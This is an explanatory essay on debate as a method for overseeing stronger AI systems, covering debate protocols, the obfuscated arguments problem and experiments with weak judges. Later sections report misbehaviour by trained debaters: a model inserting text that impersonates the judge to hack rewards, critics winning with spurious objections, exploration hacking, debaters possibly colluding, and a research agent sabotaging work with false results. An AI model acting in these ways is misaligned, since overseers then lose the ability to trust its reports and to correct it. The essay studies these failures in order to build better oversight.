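In the argument from 50 papers, suppose that exactly one paper is bad and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each is equally likely to be the bad one, which gives every paper a 98 per cent chance of being sound. He also makes it certain that exactly one paper is bad, so his probabilities imply that Alice's conclusion is false. To make money, Alice would have to name a paper for which 98 per cent is clearly wrong. If she picks one at random and says "too low", she gains 0.02 with probability 98 per cent and loses 0.98 with probability 2 per cent, which averages to zero, so Bob has defended himself without finding the flaw.

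Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If all 50 papers are sound, he can pretend that one is bad, and Alice can gain at most 0.02 by exposing him. With 66 sound papers, he would have to pretend that at least 17 were bad. He would then have to give at least one paper a probability of 74 per cent or less, and Alice could gain 0.26 by picking it.

This is why the protocol needs stability. Stability means that if Bob's probability for every sub-claim is off by at most e, the implied probability of the claim is off by at most ρ × e, where ρ is a modest number. If the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, Bob cannot profit by hiding a large error about the claim in small errors about its sub-claims. This definition comes from a July 2026 revision of the paper, which corrected a mistake in the earlier one.

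For an argument with d levels of splitting, an honest Alice can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however Bob plays. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256. If she sometimes answers wrongly, Bob can limit her average payoff to roughly 1/256 times the share of questions she answers correctly, so she does best by answering correctly.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) emphasise that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If the only argument for a true answer is unstable, Alice may be unable to earn a reward for that answer. She also earns no reward for a false answer backed by an unstable argument.

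### What the guarantee costs

The theorem is about averages over a distribution of questions. At equilibrium, Alice answers all but a small share of them correctly. That may be good enough for thousands of minor tasks, where no single mistake matters much, but a client with one important contract cannot tell whether Alice's answer about it is one of the wrong ones.

The equilibrium is also weak. It is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) then chooses the best reply. Bob can limit Alice's payoff whatever strategy she chooses, but he may need a different reply for each one. The paper therefore recommends several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) updated the estimator five times as often as the prover and report that the models still failed to learn truthful reasoning. Both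 roles used a model with only one billion parameters, so this is weak evidence against the protocol.

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice because his strategy runs hers many times. The bound on the size of his strategy includes a factor of at least 2^(2q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. That minimum is 64 for three sub-claims and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99, so the theorem is of no practical use for a vote among 99 papers.

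The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no feasible way to find him. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely, then repeatedly adjusts his probabilities to remove patterns of errors that Alice could exploit. Each adjustment requires the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute. AISI suspects that no general method avoids this and asks for natural assumptions under which a fast method exists.

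A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the proof assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, and that something like "B knows what A knows" has to hold. Two copies of one model might satisfy this if Bob can also see Alice's reasoning, but a weaker model facing a stronger one would not.

### Measuring sensitivity

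*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gives a protocol that handles the same class of arguments without most of these conditions. The protocol relies on a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. An appendix to the revised prover-estimator paper shows that this quantity is the same as the ρ in the stability condition.

Suppose a contract clause is enforceable if a certain statute is still in force and at least three of five court rulings upheld similar clauses. Alice says that the statute is in force and that four of the rulings upheld such clauses. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all her answers in it would reverse the conclusion. The statute is a sensitive block by itself, and so is any pair of the four favourable rulings.

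To compute ρ, give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero and make the total as large as possible:

ρ = max Σ w_B, where for each sub-claim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1

In the example, the statute can have weight 1 and each of the six pairs of rulings can have weight 1/3. Each ruling belongs to three pairs, so the weights of those pairs add up to 1, as allowed. The total weight is 1 + 6 × 1/3 = 3.

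This is a linear program, and every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual puts weights t_i on the sub-claims instead of the blocks and makes the total as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ t_i, where in each sensitive block the weights t_i add up to at least 1

Here the statute can have weight 1 and each favourable ruling weight 1/2, which again gives a total of 3. Since the maximum and the minimum are equal, both solutions must be optimal.

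Bob uses the dual to decide which sub-claim to check. He picks each one with probability t_i divided by the total, so he checks the statute with probability 1/3 and each favourable ruling with probability 1/6. He catches Alice with probability 1/3 if she is wrong about the statute, and with the same probability (1/6 + 1/6) if she is wrong about two rulings. If he picked evenly among the five sub-claims, he would catch a lie about the statute with probability only 1/5.

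| Rule | Alice's answers | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Statute and three of five rulings | Statute in force, four rulings favourable | 3 |
| Majority of 99 papers | 66 support | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 papers | 50 support | 50 |
| All 99 conditions must hold | All 99 hold | 99 |

For a majority vote, the best weights follow immediately from symmetry. But an irregular rule with 99 sub-claims could have up to 2⁹⁹ sensitive blocks for Bob to consider, so the rules have to be few or simple.

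### Catching a lie at depth d

The protocol fixes a limit on ρ before the debate starts.

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and answers each of them. She loses at once if her answers to the sub-claims do not imply her answer to the question.
2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of this split. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random with the probabilities from the dual, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
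4. After d levels, the judge answers whatever simple question remains. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of sub-claims that she has answered wrongly. Correcting all of them would produce the right answer to the claim, so B is a sensitive block. The weights t_i in B therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice must then defend another wrong answer. The same reasoning applies at each of the d levels, so

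Pr[Alice loses] ≥ (1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d)

If a claim is split over three levels, each into 99 sub-claims with a sensitivity of 4, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. One debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. If Alice must win all of 293 separate debates, she will succeed in defending a wrong answer less than 1 per cent of the time, and the judge will answer 293 questions instead of nearly a million.

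In doubly efficient debate, the judge answers only one question, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree. Here an honest Alice answers 3 × 99 = 297 sub-claims in each debate. The main ability the protocol requires of her is answering each sub-claim without expanding it.

The bound holds for every question and every strategy Alice could use, whatever her computing power. This guarantee, called worst-case soundness, is what the client with one important contract needs. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning each debater does best by following the rules whatever the other does. Bob now only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, without knowing what she knows or adapting to how she plays.

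A short program with a source of random numbers could play Bob's part whenever the linear program is easy to solve. This makes the protocol similar to the spot checks with a single prover. According to the paper, if a computation tolerates errors in a fraction ε of its oracle answers, its sensitivity is at most 1/ε.

In the model, the judge is still a fixed function whose answers an honest Alice can always match. If the judge instead answered one question in 1,000 wrongly at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of her 293 debates about 25 per cent of the time. Counting defeats would be fairer than punishing the first one, since an honest Alice would expect about 0.3 defeats and a dishonest one at least 4.6. The training signal is also weak, because a dishonest Alice may have a 63 in 64 chance of winning any single debate.

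### Why no protocol can ask fewer questions

The other linear program, the one with weights on blocks, gives Alice a way to hide a lie. In the statute example, she can lie about the statute with probability 1/3 and otherwise lie about a random pair of the four favourable rulings. Each ruling is in half of the six pairs, so it is false with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. All five sub-claims are then equally likely to be false, so checking only one of them catches her at most a third of the time.

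The paper extends this to whole trees. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, then for anyone who asks m questions there is a set of changed verdicts that reverses the conclusion and that they would notice with probability at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability 1 − ε in every such case, they need

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1 per cent, this means at least 63 questions, compared with the protocol's 293. The theorem holds even if an honest Bob sees the entire tree, shares everything with the judge and chooses each question based on the previous answers. But his own questions to the human oracle count towards m, so doubly efficient debate does not contradict the result.

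The bound applies to each individual tree, so no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better, even on an unusually easy tree. Doing better requires a more stable argument or some knowledge of how the judge's answers relate to one another.

Amplification therefore helps, but the gain is limited. With 99 sub-claims per split and a sensitivity of 4, an argument with N questions at the bottom takes about N^0.3 debates, multiplied by the factor for confidence. Six levels give almost a trillion questions but require only about 4⁶ = 4,096 debates before that factor. The work still grows as a power of N, much faster than in sum-check, which relies on having the formula behind the answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls it implausible that anyone could adapt such methods to human judgement.

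The paper leaves open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would help. One candidate is that similar questions tend to get similar answers. The hiding strategy only works if Alice can change any block of verdicts without changing the others. If the lawyer always gives similar clauses the same verdict, some of those changes are impossible.

### Arguments that need every step

This protocol does not help with a proof of 1,024 steps that must all be correct. If the proof is split in half ten times, both halves must hold at each split, so ρ = 2 and ρ¹⁰ = 1,024, and Bob does no better than by guessing.

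Beth Barnes, who had helped identify the obfuscated arguments problem, raised this kind of case in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She praised the technical work but thought it should not change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split claims recursively. As she read the 2025 definition of stability, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error among its sub-claims, which ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate. The newer measure allows such arguments but counts the accumulated error in full.

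Barnes said her original problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that rejecting every suspicious argument had always been an option. She would prefer a protocol that accepts a long, delicate argument if the debaters understand it well enough to find a flaw quickly. A mathematician with the right concepts can often tell at once whether a proposed lemma is false, but neither of the stable protocols takes that ability into account.

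How much this matters depends on how often an argument that a small error would break can be replaced by one that tolerates errors. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments could plausibly have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also cites Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model trained without paired sentences in the two languages may learn something that it has no short, stable argument for.

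### Is real evidence independent enough?

The 2025 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* included a way to make arguments more stable by replacing each question to the judge with several questions about separate pieces of evidence and taking the majority answer. John von Neumann used this method to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Each piece of evidence has to be very likely to give the right answer, even given the answers from the others.

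Under fractional block sensitivity, several routes to the same conclusion make an argument more stable, but extra support for each step in a single chain does not. With 11 pieces of evidence for each of 99 necessary steps, six lies about one step can still reverse the conclusion, as with 11 lawyers per passage. The sensitivity is 99 × 11/6 = 181.5, which is worse than the original 99. Suppose instead that the 99 steps form 11 separate arguments of nine steps each, and the conclusion is accepted if most of the arguments hold. If Alice says that all 11 hold but the conclusion is false, at least six of them must contain a bad step, so the sensitivity drops to 99/6 = 16.5.

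However, a low ρ describes only the form of the argument. Suppose 66 papers support Alice's statistical method, but all rely on the same faulty data set. If the judge can recognise the fault, Bob's job is easy because any paper he picks is bad. If she can't, every check passes and the false conclusion stands. The protocol guarantees only that Alice's conclusion follows from the judge's answers under the agreed rule. Whether a majority of papers is a good guide to the truth depends on how independent their errors are.

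Shared errors can remove most of the value of a large body of evidence. By the formula for effective votes, 99 papers whose errors have an average correlation of 0.2 are worth fewer than five independent ones. The prover-estimator paper cautions that asking the judge questions cannot establish independence, because that requires knowing where the evidence came from. Safety depends on the evidence here, because an argument that counts one source many times can earn a reward for a false answer, whereas an unstable argument only fails to earn a reward.

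Neither paper measures how independent real evidence is. AISI lists the question as an open problem and suggests studying it in engineering, mathematics and scientific research. It also asks whether debaters could argue about independence, with the judge deciding whether two pieces of evidence share a source. Jacob Pfau, a researcher who joined the discussion with Barnes, proposed a harder test, in which the debaters can see a textbook's proof but the judge can't, and they debate whether the proof uses a particular theorem. They would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

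I expect the answer to vary a great deal by field. Clinical trials run by separate hospitals are fairly close to independent, and researchers who combine them already test whether dropping any one trial changes the result. Software tests can also support one another, although tests written by one model may all miss the same bug. The supply contract is a much worse case, because one loophole on page 180 ruins it however good the other pages are. A majority vote of 11 lawyers who each searched the whole contract would be a stable argument in form, but it would not catch a loophole that lawyers tend to miss.

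## What experiments with debate and proof protocols show

The guarantees for debate and interactive proofs assume that provers play well and that the judge answers simple questions correctly. The people and models available for experiments may not meet these assumptions. Most experiments measure how often a weak judge picks the right answer after hearing stronger debaters, and whether the result counts as a success depends on the baseline.

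### Fair comparisons

Experiments commonly compare debate with the judge answering alone and with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Consultancy is roughly like asking a chatbot for advice and then deciding whether to accept it, except that in experiments the adviser usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, is easy to beat when that adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose the judge agrees with the adviser 80 per cent of the time when the adviser is right and 60 per cent of the time when the adviser is wrong. She then picks the right answer in (80 + 40)/2 = 60 per cent of cases. In a debate she always hears the case for the right answer, so a higher score may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one.

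Letting the adviser choose its own answer creates the opposite problem. If the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 90 per cent without checking anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) therefore measures how much an adviser gains by arguing for the truth. The measure is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, for the judge who agrees 80 per cent of the time when the adviser argues for the true answer and 60 per cent when it argues for a false one, and zero for the judge who always agrees.

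One experiment applied this measure to 100 school mathematics questions, with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. Debate rewarded honesty more than any other protocol tested. Consultancy did worse than rewarding an adviser for agreeing with the judge's unaided opinion, apparently because talking to the adviser made the judge easier to manipulate.

### Debates about hidden texts

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels to support their claims.

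Later experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters could read a long story or article, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Early tests with one or two turns did not help human judges. Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), but the advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the debaters. Khan and colleagues then got large gains with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

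| Experiment | Judge | Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 2018 | Image classifier | Six random pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Judge alone, without the text | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Judge alone, without the text | 48% | 76% |

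*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the human judges' errors under consultancy in the 2023 experiment to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote the missing passage. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts. The opponent's ability to quote missing evidence may also explain this difference.

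However, these judges mainly lacked information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the hidden-text experiment on three sets of questions and added a condition in which the judge could read the text. Debate beat consultancy, and for all but the weakest judge it also beat answering without the text. But every judge did best when it read the text and answered without the debaters.

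When an experiment hides a text of a few thousand words from the judge, she lacks information rather than computing power, since she could settle the question by reading the text. This is a fair imitation of a lawyer with an hour to review two hundred pages. The complexity theorems are mostly about a judge who has the whole input but can't do the computation, like a lawyer who has read every page and still can't work out that the definition on page 12 conflicts with the schedule on page 180. Hiding the text imitates that situation poorly.

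### Debates with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. Debate still beat consultancy, but it had no consistent advantage over the judge answering alone. As judges, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant gain. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than without it, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

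Letting the stronger model choose its answer gave a more useful result for training. With no opponent, the judge found the model about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so rewarding the model for convincing the judge would teach it to keep making convincing mistakes. When an opponent argued back, the judge caught wrong answers much more often, but it also rejected a few more right ones.

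*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a fairer form of consultancy. One model proposed and defended a solution it believed in, and in debate a critic could agree or disagree. The table shows five pairings on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The last column gives the judge's gain from debate on a score that averages its performance on right and wrong solutions, so that a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

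| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

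The gains in the first, fourth and fifth rows are statistically significant, though a simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points. These three gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The other two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A bigger difference in problem-solving ability did not guarantee a bigger gain, since the second pairing had a wider difference than the first and gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart. Those judges also checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken, and treated its objection as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the rule is easy to test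 before anyone relies on a particular judge.

Even a good protocol may stop working if the debaters are far enough ahead of the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared four oversight games at equal differences in skill. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate, but that success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. The paper also cautions that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

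### People who start out wrong

Those tests used language models in place of human judges. In October 2026, a large experiment with people gave debate some of its best support so far. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known technologies such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

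Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent under consultancy. Combining several people's differently weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

These results are encouraging but modest. The individual judges ended up less than eight points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The five human experiments had 507 participants, about 100 each, and with groups that small the final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy could easily be luck. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was far from statistically significant.

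Experiments with AI models as judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the second change may be due to chance. When groups of models discussed the question, larger groups were not significantly more accurate. In groups made up of copies of one model, a judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it. In groups of different models, the correction was more common.

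The debaters in this study knew facts that the judges did not, so it too is mainly a test of unequal knowledge. The judges also had no source text to check disputed claims against.

### Training the debaters

The theorems are about debaters that have learned to win, and a prompted model may argue differently from a trained one. Developers have also trained today's models to be honest, which may handicap the debater that has to lie.

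In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. This made the judge more accurate, but training consultants in the same way did not. Two studies posted on LessWrong in 2026 had less encouraging results. Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating several speeches and selecting among them. Having a critic helped, but optimising the critic added little. Wells and colleagues trained both sides on mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

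A team at Google DeepMind got better results with a stronger model and harder problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model learns to play both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

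Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. She added comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30 per cent of the way through training these appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with Bob, 72.6 per cent without him and 77.3 per cent when an answer key set the rewards. Debate therefore recovered 45 per cent of the accuracy lost by training with the weak judge alone instead of the answer key.

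The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers can't tell when to stop training on a task with no answer key. But slower training may explain some of the delay before the judge's verdicts got worse. The team trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate to keep the game stable, and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems.

In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of between 50 and 150 words stopped this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. Late in training, Bob rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when prompted to. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

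Another of their experiments suggests that Bob's critiques could have been better. When the team trained Bob on correct answers, he learned to judge well whether a solution was right. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. A critic may be able to identify a wrong solution without being able to convince the judge that it is wrong.

### How many turns models can sustain

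Some of the theory's results depend on long debates. Finding one bit in a 1,024-bit file took ten rounds, and a debate with only a solution and one critique can only decide problems up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Irving told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that models can't get beyond a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning because their accuracy decays. He pointed out that people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. He took this as a sign that current experiments do not yet resemble debates between superintelligent systems.

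The published results are mostly consistent with his view. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no effect either, though they note that their problems may have been too simple to need more turns. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and measured no change in the judge's performance.

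The DeepMind training runs are a partial exception. When the team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, a third turn, in which Alice answered Bob's critique, made the verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy. With the ordinary judge, the third turn brought no advantage. Alice did not argue carefully in that turn; she used capital letters and accused Bob of misconduct. Carro and colleagues gave each side three turns but ran no shorter debates for comparison, so their results do not show whether the later turns helped. The newer evidence therefore shows a benefit from a third turn only with the weakened judge, and it does not refute Irving's point.

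### Training a single prover

Developers can also train a single prover to convince a verifier. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They rewarded a large model for convincing a small verifier, either with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" prover or with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" prover. The verifier learned from examples with known answers. With training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to check also became better at recognising the helpful prover's solutions as correct, but worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes.

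Amit and colleagues kept the verifier fixed in their 2024 work on self-proving models. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the model can answer 6 and give the proof 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A badly trained model might fail to produce a proof, but the verifier will never accept a wrong answer, however the model was trained. The verifier is therefore sound in the full sense, which is possible because its checks could be written out explicitly.

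Hammond and Adam-Day instead let the verifier learn how to question the prover, and tried this on small networks and on checking computer code. Their framework shows how easily a proof system's guarantees can be lost when the system is trained. They proved that, in a simple game where the prover sends one message, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. Training a verifier also requires examples with known answers. It usually minimises the average error on those examples, which doesn't guarantee soundness because soundness concerns the worst case.

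Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek addressed false criticism in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). They trained a verifier to list the flaws in a mathematical proof and give it a mark. A verifier can be rewarded for the right mark even if it invents the flaws, so they added a second check on whether the listed flaws were real. They then used the verifier to provide rewards for a model that writes proofs. With a lot of computation for each problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. This is strong evidence that checking critiques can improve a prover. It is less informative about oversight by a weaker judge, because the verifier was a highly capable mathematical model.

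### From a theorem to a trained system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what one based on debate would have to establish. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to show four things:

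1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays that well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The share of errors stays small once the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim is that training reaches the equilibrium the theorems describe. Training can settle at a point where no small change helps either debater, although a very different strategy would do better. In the DeepMind runs, both debaters seemed to stop improving about 40 per cent of the way through, even though the separate test with correct answers showed that the model could learn to judge solutions well. A flat learning curve is therefore weak evidence that the debaters have found their best strategies. Buhl and colleagues note that the equilibrium can be computed efficiently in games small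 enough to write out as a table, but a neural network has too many possible strategies for that.

A capable model might also deliberately avoid certain strong arguments. Training can't reward arguments the model never tries, so it can keep a strategy that better play would have exposed. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and consider it the main threat to reaching the right equilibrium. They suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't relying on Bob to miss good replies. This test is less convincing if Bob is a copy of Alice and also avoids strong arguments. They suggest several other approaches, such as sampling many answers from a trusted model to see what better play would earn, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

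Kenton and colleagues ran a mild version of such a test in 2026 by telling Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as before. But the instruction did not give Alice a goal of protecting its behaviour from training, so this result does not show what a model with that goal would do.

The third and fourth claims limit where the argument applies. Buhl and colleagues would keep training the agent while it works, so that its behaviour cannot drift far between updates. Suppose the worst single decision costs £1,000 and developers retrain the agent after every 100 decisions. The agent can do at most £100,000 of damage before the next correction. But if one bad supply contract could bankrupt a client, even a single mistake may be too expensive.

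The small share of errors may not be random either. UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a model that chooses where its errors fall. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error is as harmful as the agent can make it. They would confine the agent to a data centre with no outside connection, reset it regularly and require each research paper it sends out to pass all of several separate debates.

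### Mistakes that judges share

The second claim depends on the human answers at the end of each debate. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones, like the misread bit in the file of 1,024, do not. Irving's team at UK AISI has proposed a partial remedy that assumes people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which.

The remedy lets Bob, who is arguing against Alice's claim, overrule the judge on some questions. He commits to a rule that selects at most a fraction ε of the questions, and he can replace the human answers to those with whatever he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that holds under every such set of changes.

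In the example where 66 of 99 papers support Alice, she keeps her majority if Bob changes 16 answers but loses it if he changes 17. The remedy therefore accepts largely the same arguments as the protocols that require stability.

Bob's rule would usually be too long to write down. UK AISI suggests borrowing from cross-examination and asking a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, whether he would reject a given question. The judge can ask Cliff random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to plan all his rejections before the debate starts, which may be very hard, and it is unclear how well the method works when the debaters have limited computing power.

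A harder problem is deciding which set of questions ε is a fraction of. Suppose lawyers misjudge one clause in 1,000 among the contracts they normally see. Trained debaters might steer nearly every debate towards the kind of clause lawyers misjudge, and the lawyers would then be wrong most of the time. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

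Choosing a value for ε is also difficult, because many of the questions have no known answers to check people's judgements against. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal was to give some questions larger teams and more time, and see how often the verdict changes. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. That would find the largest ε that still allows useful work, but this may be too small to protect against the judges' actual mistakes.
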